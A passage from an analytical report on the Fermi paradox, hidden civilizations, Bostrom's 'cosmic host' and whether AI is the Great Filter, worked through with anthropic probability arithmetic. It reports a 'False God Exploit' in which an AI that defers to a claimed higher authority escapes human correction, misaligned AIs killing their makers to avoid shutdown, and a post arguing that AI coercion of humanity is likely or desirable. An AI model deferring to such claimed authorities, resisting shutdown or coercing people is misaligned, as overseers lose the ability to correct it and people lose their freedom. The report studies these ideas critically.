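Another problem is that we see no sign of efforts to stop waste. A civilization saving resources for a trillion years should try to prevent gas from escaping from galaxies, for example, or heavy stars from collapsing into black holes. Armstrong concedes in *Hidden universal expansion* that it is hard to explain why such work would be permanently invisible.

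Civilizations that are active but hard to see, like the machines in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, would affect us in much the same way, because the galaxies they hold would not be available to us.

### Civilizations that watch

The astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973. It holds that other civilizations are hiding from us. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, thinks this is the most plausible explanation for why nobody has ever taken over Earth if the galaxy is full of technology. The only good alternative, in his view, is that technological species have always been very rare.

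Crawford nevertheless leans towards thinking civilizations are rare, because he sees no reason why many independent civilizations would all keep the same rules. Simulations give this some support. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) finds that under most assumptions, a galaxy's civilizations form several groups that have no contact with each other, any of which could decide to contact us. For a single group to be in charge, civilizations must be numerous, last several million years on average, and appear no more than a few million years apart. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) adds that control must pass from one civilization to the next without a break, which requires at least one early civilization to last an extremely long time.

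These results count more against a zoo run by agreement than against one run by a single old power that reached our region first and prevents anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Sandberg and colleagues' sleepers would also have to do something like this, by limiting the technology of young civilizations in their territory or eventually absorbing them.

Armstrong points out that most theories on which civilizations are common have trouble explaining why we see none, but the zoo hypothesis predicts that we would see none. In Finnveden's calculation, if one Earth-like planet in 10¹⁵ produced an expanding civilization, the chance of finding our galaxy untouched would be one in 36 million. If the same civilizations were hiding from us, the chance would be close to 100%. So seeing a silent sky should raise the odds of the zoo hypothesis by a factor of about 36 million, relative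 to the theory that these civilizations expand without hiding.

The silent sky doesn't favor the zoo hypothesis over the theory that life is extremely rare, since both predict it. The self-indication assumption (SIA) does favor the zoo hypothesis, because it allows for many more civilizations like ours. Armstrong still gives it a low starting probability, since it supposes that powerful beings control what we see, and they could have shown us almost anything. He also expects it to become less likely as our telescopes improve and we become more visible. If we successfully launched self-copying AIs to other stars, he thinks we could be fairly sure there was no zoo.

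Finnveden sets the hypothesis aside because we would have very little power if it were true. If watchers confine us to the solar system, we get one star out of 10²². Counting copies of us doesn't help much, because what matters is the fraction of all resources that civilizations like ours control. Suppose watchers leave a millionth of the universe to young civilizations. However many copies of us there are, our shared choice affects at most that millionth. If a universe where civilizations like ours control half of everything is equally likely, it has 500,000 times as much at stake.

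So someone could think the zoo hypothesis fairly probable and still mostly ignore it when making decisions about the far future. (Finnveden adds the condition that its starting probability is low, but with a gap this large, even a high probability might not make it decisive.)

Quiet civilizations watching Earth might stop a misaligned AI from spreading. If there is a 10% chance that they exist and would succeed, the expected harm to the rest of the universe falls by 10%. But they would have as much reason to stop an aligned AI from taking the same galaxies, and we have no evidence that they would protect us. Any watchers have already let Earth go through mass extinctions and two world wars, so they might well let an AI kill everyone and step in only when it tried to leave Earth.

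### Civilizations that died

Dead civilizations take nothing from us, and we can't harm them. They matter mainly because a galaxy full of ruins would suggest a late filter.

Crawford shows how many quiet civilizations there could have been without our noticing. Suppose one technological species arises in our galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist today, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, too far for our searches to have found it. But ten billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, and roughly one star in ten would have hosted one.

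After a civilization dies, its planet may also produce another. Crawford thinks a planet like Earth could produce technological species many times, perhaps dozens of times in a billion years or more. If he is right, q would be higher than the table suggests. Mogensen's doubts about whether evolution often produces cumulative culture apply here too.

Crawford suggests looking for the remains in dust on the Moon. Any civilization that mines asteroids will create a lot of debris, and starlight will push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some should drift into our solar system, and even watchers who hid everything else might be unable to keep them out. If we found grains of artificial alloys in lunar soil, we would know that we aren't the first to reach space. We still wouldn't know whether the others had died, stayed near home or gone into hiding, so we would learn little about how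 much of the universe is open to us.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

So far in this report, other civilizations have mattered because of what they would do with resources or what an AI might do to them. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that their wishes should also influence what kind of AI we build. The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, gods, or people running a computer simulation we live in.

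Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. We might be in a simulation, in which case somebody is running it. The universe might be infinite, or large enough that advanced civilizations are almost certain to exist somewhere. There might also be many universes, or a god. His argument doesn't rely on civilizations close enough for us to see, and he thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any. Our failure to see any is therefore very weak evidence against a cosmic host.

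Members of the host might develop shared norms by dealing with each other directly, or by predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own. They could even influence places they can't reach. If we care about what happens in a distant member's region, and that member bases its actions there on how it expects us to behave, we have a reason to behave as it would like. This is close to evidential cooperation, but Bostrom also gives moral reasons to respect the host's preferences. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

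He concludes that we should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms, cooperates with others and doesn't try to take as much as it can. An AI that perfectly served human wishes but ignored everyone else's would not meet this standard.

Bostrom suspects that the host would want us to build superintelligence, which could work out the norms better than we can and would have the power to act on them. If so, the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely we never build it. He compares a six-month pause in which the leading developer voluntarily stops to check its safety measures with one in which governments impose a worldwide ban. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because the institutions that enforce it may grow stronger while it lasts. He thinks the passage of time itself matters relatively little to the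 host, which fits with how few galaxies we lose by waiting.

The host might also prefer that we solve alignment. Most humans would choose one guaranteed galaxy over a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values could be content with a modest share. A misaligned AI is more likely to want everything. But Bostrom notes that if alignment failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might prefer that we fail too.

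### Whether we could know what the host wants

That exception shows that the argument can tell us little unless we know who the host is. Bostrom admits that we often don't know what cosmic norms would require. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 reply, accepts that humility towards the host is sensible, but its main practical objection is that we can't follow norms without knowing what they are.

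The reply divides Bostrom's case into five assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Advanced civilizations must be rational in roughly our sense, be able to coordinate over vast distances, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%.

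Quiet civilizations make the middle steps harder to believe. A civilization that stays home may not care what happens elsewhere, one that hides may avoid all contact, and one that sleeps may wake up and reject whatever the others agreed to. If the host is only a small part of all advanced life, there is less reason to treat its wishes as the norms of the universe. The reply also points out that a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it is domination, which might give us a prudential reason to obey but not a moral one.

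The reply suggests some norms that cooperative civilizations might share: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being that matters morally, put preventing extreme suffering first, cooperate with others, and avoid irreversible steps. Many people would want most of these from an AI anyway. To the extent that the host wants them too, we have another reason to do what we already had reason to do. We know least about whether the host wants things we wouldn't choose, such as faster development.

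*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a sympathetic religious response, argues against doubting the host's existence on the grounds that it is incoherent to expect a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But someone could consistently believe that we are among the first civilizations, or that the others are too far away to matter. Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only that a host exists, not what it wants, and people who believe in a god disagree a great deal about what that god wants.

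Bostrom's best answer is to leave the question to the superintelligence. If it aimed to serve the host and concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, it could shut itself down. But we would have to align it to a target we can't check. If it told us that the host wanted Earth's resources used in some surprising way, we couldn't tell whether it had discovered a cosmic norm or made a mistake.

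Current AI systems show little sign of caring about a host by default. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up to the 2026 reply, gave several models 30 fictional scenarios and asked them to choose among human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Almost every model ranked the host last. Without special instructions, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of cases and two versions of Claude Opus in 3% to 7%. When the instructions expressed 90% confidence that a host exists, Gemini's figure rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only three.

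Most of these results come from three runs per model, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. They are probably better evidence of how companies train their models than of what a superintelligence would conclude. But they suggest that an AI's attitude to a host could depend heavily on its training and instructions, which is a problem for anyone hoping it would find the right answer on its own.

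In one of the follow-up's recorded conversations, Gemini identified a risk it called the "False God Exploit". If an AI will defer to a cosmic host, anyone who convinces it that they speak for the host can control it. Human overseers would then have trouble correcting the AI, because it would believe it was obeying a higher authority.

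## Whether the silent sky is evidence about how dangerous AI is

People disagree about whether the silent sky is evidence that AI is dangerous. Some think it shows that AI destroys civilizations before they can spread through space. Others reply that an AI that killed its makers would spread through space itself, so the silence must have another cause. A few go further and argue that AI can't be very dangerous, because if civilizations often lost control of it, one of their AIs would have reached us by now.

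Most of these arguments assume that many civilizations have reached our stage. If hardly any have, the sky would look the same whether AI is deadly or harmless.

### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that other technological civilizations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early on. AI advances quickly because it is mostly a computing problem. Settling other planets is much slower because it takes a lot of energy and people are hard to keep alive in space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive on Earth within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take centuries. A civilization would therefore face the most dangerous period of AI development while everyone still lived on one planet.

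AI could destroy a civilization before becoming superintelligent. Rival states might hand military decisions to AI systems, which could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. If a civilization survived that stage, a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

Garrett then estimates how many civilizations we should expect to hear. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the galaxy produces about one civilization per century. If each one transmits for L years, the number transmitting at any time is

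N ≈ 0.01 × L.

If AI ends most civilizations after 100 to 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, so the failure of radio searches to find anyone is unsurprising. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett suggested that the typical lifetime might be under 100 years, roughly the time between 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, and 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence.

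The theory's match with the radio searches is weak evidence for it, because rare life would explain the search results equally well. Garrett notes that biologists suggest much lower values for the factors that cover life and intelligence. If the product of those factors is one in a million instead of one in ten, we should expect only 0.1 civilizations in the galaxy at any time, even if each lasts a million years.

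Short lifetimes also fail to explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. At one new civilization per century, ten million would have arisen in the last billion years. If each had a one in 14 million chance of producing something that spread across the galaxy, we would have about an even chance of finding it unsettled. The AIs themselves could spread, and Garrett accepts that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to doing so.

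*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) had already made a similar proposal. *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”* (Al-Sibai) reports Bailey's further warning that sending signals an alien AI could detect "may not be in our best interest". That warning makes sense only if the AI outlives its makers, and then we need to explain why it hasn't come here.

### Why a misaligned AI makes a poor filter

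Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, made this objection in a 2010 post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. An AI that kills its makers and takes over their galaxy can't explain why nothing spreads through space, because the AI itself would be spreading.

In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis (2015) quotes Hanson's argument that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis adds that this creates a tension between two common beliefs, that the filter is late and that expanding AI is the main danger. The more confident we are in a late filter, the less we should think that expanding AI is the main danger, because none of the civilizations that failed left such an AI behind. If we are instead confident that expanding AI is the main danger, we should think the filter is early, because otherwise another civilization's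 AI would be here.

Someone who is sure the filter is late therefore has reason to prioritize other dangers. In the discussion of an earlier version of the post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant noted that a late filter would imply that some unidentified danger is much more likely to destroy us than runaway AI is.

But AI can be very likely to kill us without being the filter. Lewis concludes that the silence is substantial evidence for attributing less of our total risk to AI, but also gives an example of why it might not be. Perhaps only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of getting through the development of superintelligence safely. Such a civilization would see an empty sky and still have a 90% chance of disaster.

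The silence is evidence about how often civilizations expand, but an expanding AI looks much the same from a distance whether or not it is aligned. Suppose that 90% of AIs are misaligned under one theory and 10% under another, but that every AI expands under both. The two theories predict the same sky, so seeing nothing can't help us choose between them. If misaligned AIs were somewhat less likely to expand than aligned ones, the silence would slightly favour the theory on which AI is more dangerous.

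*IABIED and The Fermi Paradox*, a reader's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the same issue. The reader takes the book to be offering humanity two paths. We can rush ahead and build a misaligned superintelligence, or we can pause, solve alignment and build one later. On both paths, a superintelligence from Earth eventually spreads through the galaxy, so the reader asks why one from elsewhere hasn't already done so. The reader concludes that life like ours must be exceedingly rare, with at least one giant bottleneck behind us. That conclusion is sensible given those premises, and it doesn't weaken the book's warning about AI.

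*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a very short post from 2014, argues that if AI could easily colonize the universe, the filter must come before AI. We may be about to build AI, so the filter must also come before us, unless AI is much harder to build than it looks. Progress in AI since 2014 has made that exception less plausible.

Miller (2018) concludes in *When two existential risks are better than one* that if a late filter and an unfriendly AI can't both threaten us, strong evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than strong evidence for only one. Suppose, for example, that there is a 25% chance that AI threatens us, a 25% chance that a late filter does, and a 50% chance that neither does. Suppose also that we are either good judges, who find evidence only for real dangers, or alarmists, who find evidence for both dangers whatever the truth is. If we find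 evidence only for AI, we must be good judges, so we are certainly in danger. If we find evidence for both, we must be alarmists, so the chance that we are safe is still 50%.

This works only if false alarms tend to occur together. If the two kinds of evidence were misleading independently of each other, having both would be worse news than having one.

### AIs that kill their makers and then stop

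Garrett could still be right if AIs usually destroy their civilizations and then don't spread into space. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that machine intelligence might not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection wouldn't have shaped it. Walton replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that anything that copies itself imperfectly is subject to selection, and that AIs spread across a galaxy couldn't stay identical because messages between them would take too long. Walton also finds it contrived that an AI would be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers but have no interest in expanding.

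An AI might kill people because they could switch it off, yet have no goals beyond its own planet, so the combination isn't quite as odd as Walton suggests. One participant in the discussion of the 2014 post expected many early AIs to have such local goals, because cautious developers would limit their systems' goals and weapons makers would have no use for other stars. More energy would help with almost any goal, but energy from another star system would take so long to collect that it may be no use to an AI with a task to finish on its own planet.

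Even an AI with a local goal might send out probes as a precaution. In the discussion of Lewis's post, someone imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might drug everyone, blow up the Sun and shut itself down. Another participant pointed out that an AI maximizing its chance of success would also send out probes, in case the Sun hadn't been properly destroyed or aliens tried to restore it. In a reply to *AI as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, Alexey Turchin wrote that an AI could launch self-copying probes that would keep spreading after it broke down.

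So some AIs might stop, but it is much harder to believe that nearly all of them do. Explaining the silence this way still leaves us to explain why every machine civilization stays home, which is as puzzling as why every biological one would. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* makes a similar reply to Garrett, arguing that it is hard to explain why a civilization with AI and factories that run themselves wouldn't send out at least a few quiet probes or archives. The paper accepts Popov's suggestion that AIs may not share the human desire for prestige, but denies that this would keep them all at home, because an AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or study rare biospheres would have good reasons to travel.

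It is more plausible that the AI and its makers die together, as in Garrett's war scenario, and Walton also prefers this version. To explain the silent sky, it would still have to happen to almost every civilization. Civilizations probably invent things in different orders, as a participant in the 2014 discussion noted, so a technology would be a reliable filter only if it nearly always arrived just before superintelligence. The participant suggested AI-powered weapons, which fits Garrett's theory well. But some species should be better than we are at avoiding wars, and a few of them would be enough to fill the galaxy.

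Hanson suggested in 2010 that people who fear AI mainly because of the Great Filter should worry most about "unambitious" AI, which would have no use for the rest of the universe. He wondered whether AI designers should make ambition their first priority, since it seems easier to design than friendliness. This is almost the opposite of Riché's idea of training AI not to expand into space if alignment fails. An ambitious misaligned AI would get something from Earth past the filter, but it would still kill us, and it might take galaxies from other civilizations.

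*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 post, proposes that AIs usually hold their civilizations back. It argues that either humanity is first or something stops civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the universe. A huge space industry requires a great deal of computing, and anyone with that much will find it profitable to build human-level AI long before they settle the galaxy. Since humans would never agree to stay small for long, the post concludes that AI is probably what stops such civilizations from expanding.

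An AI could do this by persuading everyone, forcing them or killing them. According to the post, force is the most likely method, because persuasion would have to work on everybody forever, and an AI that killed everyone would have to choose to stay small itself. In the post's view, a good future with AI therefore probably can't leave humans free to pursue their own ambitions, so it suggests aiming for a more humane form of coercion.

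The argument requires nearly every dominant AI to want a small civilization. Power over everyone else helps an AI get what it wants, but it might want a large civilization. When a reader pointed out that we don't see large AI civilizations either, the author replied that without domination, we need to explain why both the biological species and their AIs stay small. That is a good reason to prefer domination to other theories on which civilizations are common but quiet, but not to the theory that hardly any civilization gets as far as we have. The post gives that theory little weight because it would be surprising if humanity were first, but we would only have to be first within range, not in the whole universe.

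### The argument that AI is probably safe

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* starts from the principle that humanity isn't special, so anything that can happen here has probably happened in countless other places. If AIs often took over planets and kept growing, we should see stars behaving strangely, or an AI should have arrived here. The post argues that fast expansion can't explain the absence of AIs nearby. Our local group of galaxies contains over a trillion stars, many as old as the Sun, and a fast-moving AI could cross it in a tiny fraction of the age of the universe.

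The post concludes that some unknown limit will stop growth before our energy use rises by another five to seven orders of magnitude. According to the post, that limit might be self-destruction, but there is no good reason to worry about an AI that takes over and grows without end.

One commenter accused the post of cherry-picking because it counts the absence of alien AIs as evidence that AI isn't dangerous, but doesn't count the absence of any aliens at all as evidence against its assumption that many civilizations came before us. Civilizations that survived AI could have reached us too. This objection seems decisive unless we have a separate reason to think civilizations like ours are common.

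Even if there is a limit on growth, it might not protect us. An AI could kill everyone without using more energy than humanity already does. If something prevented all growth beyond a thousand times our current energy consumption, the sky would stay silent and a misaligned AI could still take over Earth. The post's author replied to a similar comment that an AI would be unlikely to consume the Earth and then stop for no reason. But if the post is right about the limit, the limit would force the AI to stop.

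Another commenter noted that the best catalogue of individual stars covers only about 1% of those in the Milky Way, and that astronomers have checked just a small fraction of the catalogued stars for waste heat. There could be AIs around some of the unchecked stars, but that doesn't explain why none of them has come here.

### How much the silence can tell us

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on our starting assumptions. Suppose there were either 0 or 100 earlier civilizations close enough for us to know if they had expanded, and we think the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose also that AI leads to visible expansion in either 50% or 1% of civilizations.

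If there were no earlier civilizations, silence is certain. If there were 100 and each had a 50% chance of expanding, the chance that none did is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If each had a 1% chance, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Averaging over the empty and crowded cases gives the overall chance of silence:

- if AI leads to expansion 50% of the time: ½ × 1 + ½ × 10⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.50
- if AI leads to expansion 1% of the time: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.37 ≈ 0.68

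So silence favours the 1% figure by 0.68/0.50, or about 1.4 to 1. If we start with even odds between the two figures, the probability of the 1% figure rises from 50% to 58%. The ratio could not exceed 2 to 1 even for a theory on which AI never leads to expansion. Silence would be certain on that theory, but it already has a 50% chance under the 50% figure, because there may have been nobody to expand.

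More generally, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability we first gave to there being no earlier civilizations.

| Starting probability of no earlier civilizations | Ratio favouring 1% over 50% | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1% | 37 | 100 |
| 0% | Over 10²⁹ | No limit |

Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise, and *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* assumes that we aren't special, so both arguments belong in or near the bottom row. People who think life may well be extremely rare, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* suggests, belong nearer the top, and the silent sky should hardly change their minds about how dangerous AI is.

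The self-indication assumption (SIA) also changes the answer. Suppose the crowded world has 101 civilizations like ours for every one in the empty world. SIA gives the crowded world 101 times the weight, and the two totals become

- for 50%: ½ × 1 + ½ × 101 × 10⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.5
- for 1%: ½ × 1 + ½ × 101 × 0.37 ≈ 19

The ratio is now about 38 to 1. (This assumes that we come after the other 100. If we could be any of the 101, including the first, it is about 22 to 1.)

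Someone who considers the two figures equally likely should start with a 25.5% chance that AI from Earth leads to visible expansion. The silent sky lowers that chance to about 22% without SIA and 2% with it. It is therefore either weak or nearly conclusive evidence for the lower figure, depending on whether one accepts SIA, which philosophers still dispute.

One participant in the discussion of Lewis's post gave a reason to start near the top of the table. It would be much less surprising if fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produced intelligent life than if fewer than one civilization in 10¹⁰⁰ avoided destroying itself. SIA largely overrides this starting belief, but the participant noted that it also favours the idea that we live in a simulation. If there is even a one in a million chance that simulated people outnumber everyone else by billions to one, SIA makes it likely that we are simulated.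 So if we trust the 38 to 1 figure, the empty sky might be part of the simulation, and may then be very weak evidence about real civilizations.

Even a ratio of 38 to 1 doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Expansion might be rare because AI-driven wars kill everyone, because pandemics do so before anyone builds advanced AI, or because aligned AIs choose not to expand. If these explanations all imply the same 1% figure, the silence doesn't change their relative odds. SIA favours a late filter in general, but it doesn't show whether that filter is AI. The silence is evidence against the theory that civilizations like ours often produce an expanding AI of any kind, so it should lower our hopes for aligned expansion as well as our fears of misaligned expansion.

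### When AI expands close to the speed of light

Olson's calculation showed that a civilization expanding almost as fast as light gives little warning before it arrives. An AI crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would take about 100,100 years, while the light from its departure would take 100,000, so even a civilization on the far side would have only about a century of warning.

A participant in the discussion of Lewis's post argued that the visibility objection fails because only civilizations that no AI has overrun can look at the sky. If AIs travel at almost the speed of light, nearly all of these civilizations will see no sign of them, however common AI disasters are. Another participant thought that dismissing the danger of AI because we see no AIs in the sky was like dismissing the danger of giant asteroids because none has killed us yet.

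This explains why we might not see an expanding AI that is still on its way, but not why none has already arrived. Another participant replied that if expanding AIs were common, very few civilizations could appear in untouched galaxies this late, and most that saw empty skies would have lived much earlier. In the numerical example, if AI leads to expansion half the time, a civilization with 100 predecessors has one chance in 10³⁰ of finding its galaxy untouched.

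How much this matters depends again on how we reason from our own existence. With expansion this fast, a civilization that exists and has not been overrun should expect to see an empty sky whether AI expands 50% of the time or 1% of the time. If we consider only that expectation, the silence favours neither figure. SIA gives a different result because it also counts how many such civilizations there would be. If we knew that we had appeared late, that could be further evidence, but whether we did is disputed.

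*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a 2023 post, considers an AI that could travel faster than light. The first such AI might take over the universe before most other civilizations could evolve. Everyone who ever looked at the sky would then belong to one of the first few civilizations, and they would see nothing even if AI killed every civilization that built it. The post notes that faster-than-light travel may be impossible, and that the universe may be too large for even such an AI to fill. If AI can't travel faster than light, later civilizations can still arise beyond its reach, and some of them would see it approaching.

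## Whether a filter still ahead raises or lowers the stakes

People who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) should expect most of the filter to be late, whether or not AI is part of it. That could be a reason to work harder against whatever lies ahead, or to think we will almost certainly fail, in which case little of the far future depends on what we do.

### Grace's three worlds

Katja Grace set out the argument in *SIA doomsday* (2010) by comparing three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. SIA therefore raises the probability of the third world from a third to three fifths. With a million planets per world, it would rise to 99.9998%.

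Hanson, who publicized the argument in *Very Bad News*, had favoured the self-indication assumption (SIA) partly because it blocks an older argument for doom. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the eventual total is 200 billion, we are about halfway through the order of births, but if it is 200 trillion, we are among the first 0.05%. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to 1. SIA cancels this effect by favouring the long future by the same factor, because it contains 1,000 times as many people.

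Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* why SIA doesn't also block the filter argument. In the older doomsday argument, the two futures differ only in how many people come after us. A late filter also means that more civilizations reach our stage, and SIA favours worlds where more do.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), tests two other rules, full non-indexical conditioning and SSA. Full non-indexical conditioning weights each world by how likely it is to contain anyone with exactly your experiences, and it usually agrees with SIA. SSA's results depend on who is in the reference class. If the class includes later people who have survived the dangers ahead, SSA favours a large filter between them and us, because such a filter would make people like us a bigger share of the class. If the class also includes earlier creatures, SSA favours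 smaller filters behind us. It gives no evidence about steps between stages that the class leaves out.

*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of the thesis, concludes that we should expect a larger future filter if one of these rules is probably correct. That seems too strong for SSA, since someone using SSA can avoid the conclusion by comparing us only with civilizations at our own stage.

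Under SIA, the shift can be enormous. In *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021), Mark Xu and Carl Shulman quote an extreme case from Grace. We start out thinking there is a one in a billion chance that half the filter, measured in powers of ten, is ahead, and are otherwise sure that at least one in ten civilizations at our stage gets through. Suppose that only one of 10²² stars ever produces an expanding civilization. Then 10¹¹ civilizations reach our stage if half the filter is ahead, and at most ten do otherwise. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by at least ten billion, which raises the one in a billion chance to at least 91%.

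### Two objections to the argument

*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* originally objected that the number of other planets with civilizations is irrelevant, because we know we are on Earth and there is only one Earth nearby. It later withdrew this objection because it had taken Earth's civilization for granted. Suppose life arises on one of four planets if the filter is early, and on all four if it is late. Earth then has a one in four chance of life if the filter is early, and is certain to have it if the filter is late. Our existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though we know which planet we are on.

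*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and the number of civilizations that should have expanded by now depends on when they began to appear. If civilizations everywhere began appearing only recently, many could be at our stage and the sky could still look empty, even without a late filter. But if many exist now, many probably existed a few million years ago too, and some of those have had time to spread.

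### How much SIA lowers our chances

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) expresses the argument as a formula. Here γ is the rate at which civilizations reach our stage in empty space, and q\* (distinct from q, the replaceable share) is the chance that such a civilization later expands between galaxies. If expansion happens at speed v, the fraction of space still empty today is e^(−γq\*v³s), where s measures how many opportunities there have been for expansion to reach a typical place. The number of civilizations that see what we see is proportional to γ times that fraction.

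Nobody knows γ to within many powers of ten, so Olson and Ord treat each power of ten as equally likely, which gives γ a starting probability density proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ gives

∫ γ e^(−γq\*v³s) × (1/γ) dγ = 1/(q\*v³s).

If P(q\*) is our starting probability for each value of q\*, SIA changes it to one proportional to P(q\*)/q\*. This is because if civilizations are half as likely to expand, twice as many can reach our stage before space fills up.

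For example, suppose we think q\* is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Dividing by q\* gives weights of 2, 20 and 200, so the probabilities become about 1%, 9% and 90%. Our overall chance of expanding falls from 18.5% to about 1.4%.

Olson and Ord show that we can't assume q\* is low only because civilizations choose to stay home, comforting as that would be. If q\* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after surviving, the same formula applies to both chances, and to every independent obstacle that all civilizations at our stage must face.

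A better search of the sky wouldn't change the result for q\*, whether it found many expanding civilizations or none. Olson and Ord find that the only new evidence that would change it is our own expansion. If we began to expand, our probabilities for q\* would return to where they started, but we would no longer need to forecast whether we would succeed.

The formula requires a wide range of values for γ. Someone who is already sure that civilizations are extremely rare can accept SIA and keep their original estimate of q\*, because space would be nearly empty however many of them expanded. So can someone who was certain from the start that almost no civilization expands.

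Olson and Ord suggest testing this reasoning through its other prediction, that expansion is slow. SIA divides the probability of each speed v by v³, so someone who began by thinking 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower figure. If engineers found that much faster travel was practical, that would count against SIA and therefore against the pessimistic forecast for q\*.

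But the test may be weak. Slow civilizations are easier to see before they arrive, so an empty sky is evidence against them. If our searches would have found half of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, the 99.9% falls to 63%. If they would have found all of them, it falls back to 50%, and fast spacecraft would not be evidence for or against SIA. If Hanson and colleagues are right that we would have noticed visible expansion, the prediction about speed mostly disappears, but the prediction about q\* remains.

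### Whether to work harder or give up

Grace's argument made Hanson want better refuges, where some people could survive a catastrophe. This is a natural response to learning that a danger is greater than we thought. But if our chance of reaching the galaxies is only 1.4%, the far future we are trying to protect will probably never exist, and neither will most of the value we hoped to gain.

The right response depends on what the work achieves. The table uses the three values of q\* above, counts only our own civilization, and assumes that 100 units of resources are at stake if we get through the filter.

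| What the work does | Expected gain before the SIA update | Expected gain after it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1% of the danger | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Adds one percentage point to our chance of success | 1 | 1 |
| Raises our chance of success by a tenth of its current value | 1.85 | 0.14 |

If a single danger makes up the whole filter, we might remove a fixed share of it, as in the first row. Grace's argument then makes the work slightly more valuable. If there are many dangers, the last row is more realistic, because solving one problem leaves the others. For example, if we had a 65% chance of passing each of ten obstacles, we would have about a 1.3% chance of passing them all. Removing one would gain only 0.7 units, compared with 35 if it were the only obstacle. This is close to Thorstad's point that reducing one risk is worth much less if the other risks stay high.

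*Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) concerns whether our plans will work, not how much is at stake. It begins with a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to find him. Shulman argues that if nearly every civilization at our stage fails, then nearly every plan that such civilizations adopt must fail too, so our adopting a plan is strong evidence that it won't work.

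If one civilization in a billion gets through the Great Filter and one in a hundred adopts a certain plan, the plan can work for at most one in ten million of its adopters. We could expect better odds only if we believed that almost no other civilizations ever try anything as good. Shulman notes that knowing about the filter wouldn't make us unusual enough, since many other civilizations would know about it too.

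The argument is much weaker if the filter is milder. With q\* at 0.005, a plan that one civilization in a hundred adopts could still work half the time. The argument also assumes that we are already confident in a late filter. If we found a plan that was easy to think of and clearly worked, we should instead conclude that the filter probably isn't ahead. A plan can also be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Shulman accepts that a strategy might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. With whole galaxies at stake, a small improvement could be worth a lot.

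In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen considers a related argument for doom that he thinks survives even if the older doomsday argument fails. He suggests that we could avoid its gloomy implications by becoming much less confident that we can affect humanity's long-run future. That would also weaken the case that a great deal depends on what we do now.

### Why the two responses may cancel out

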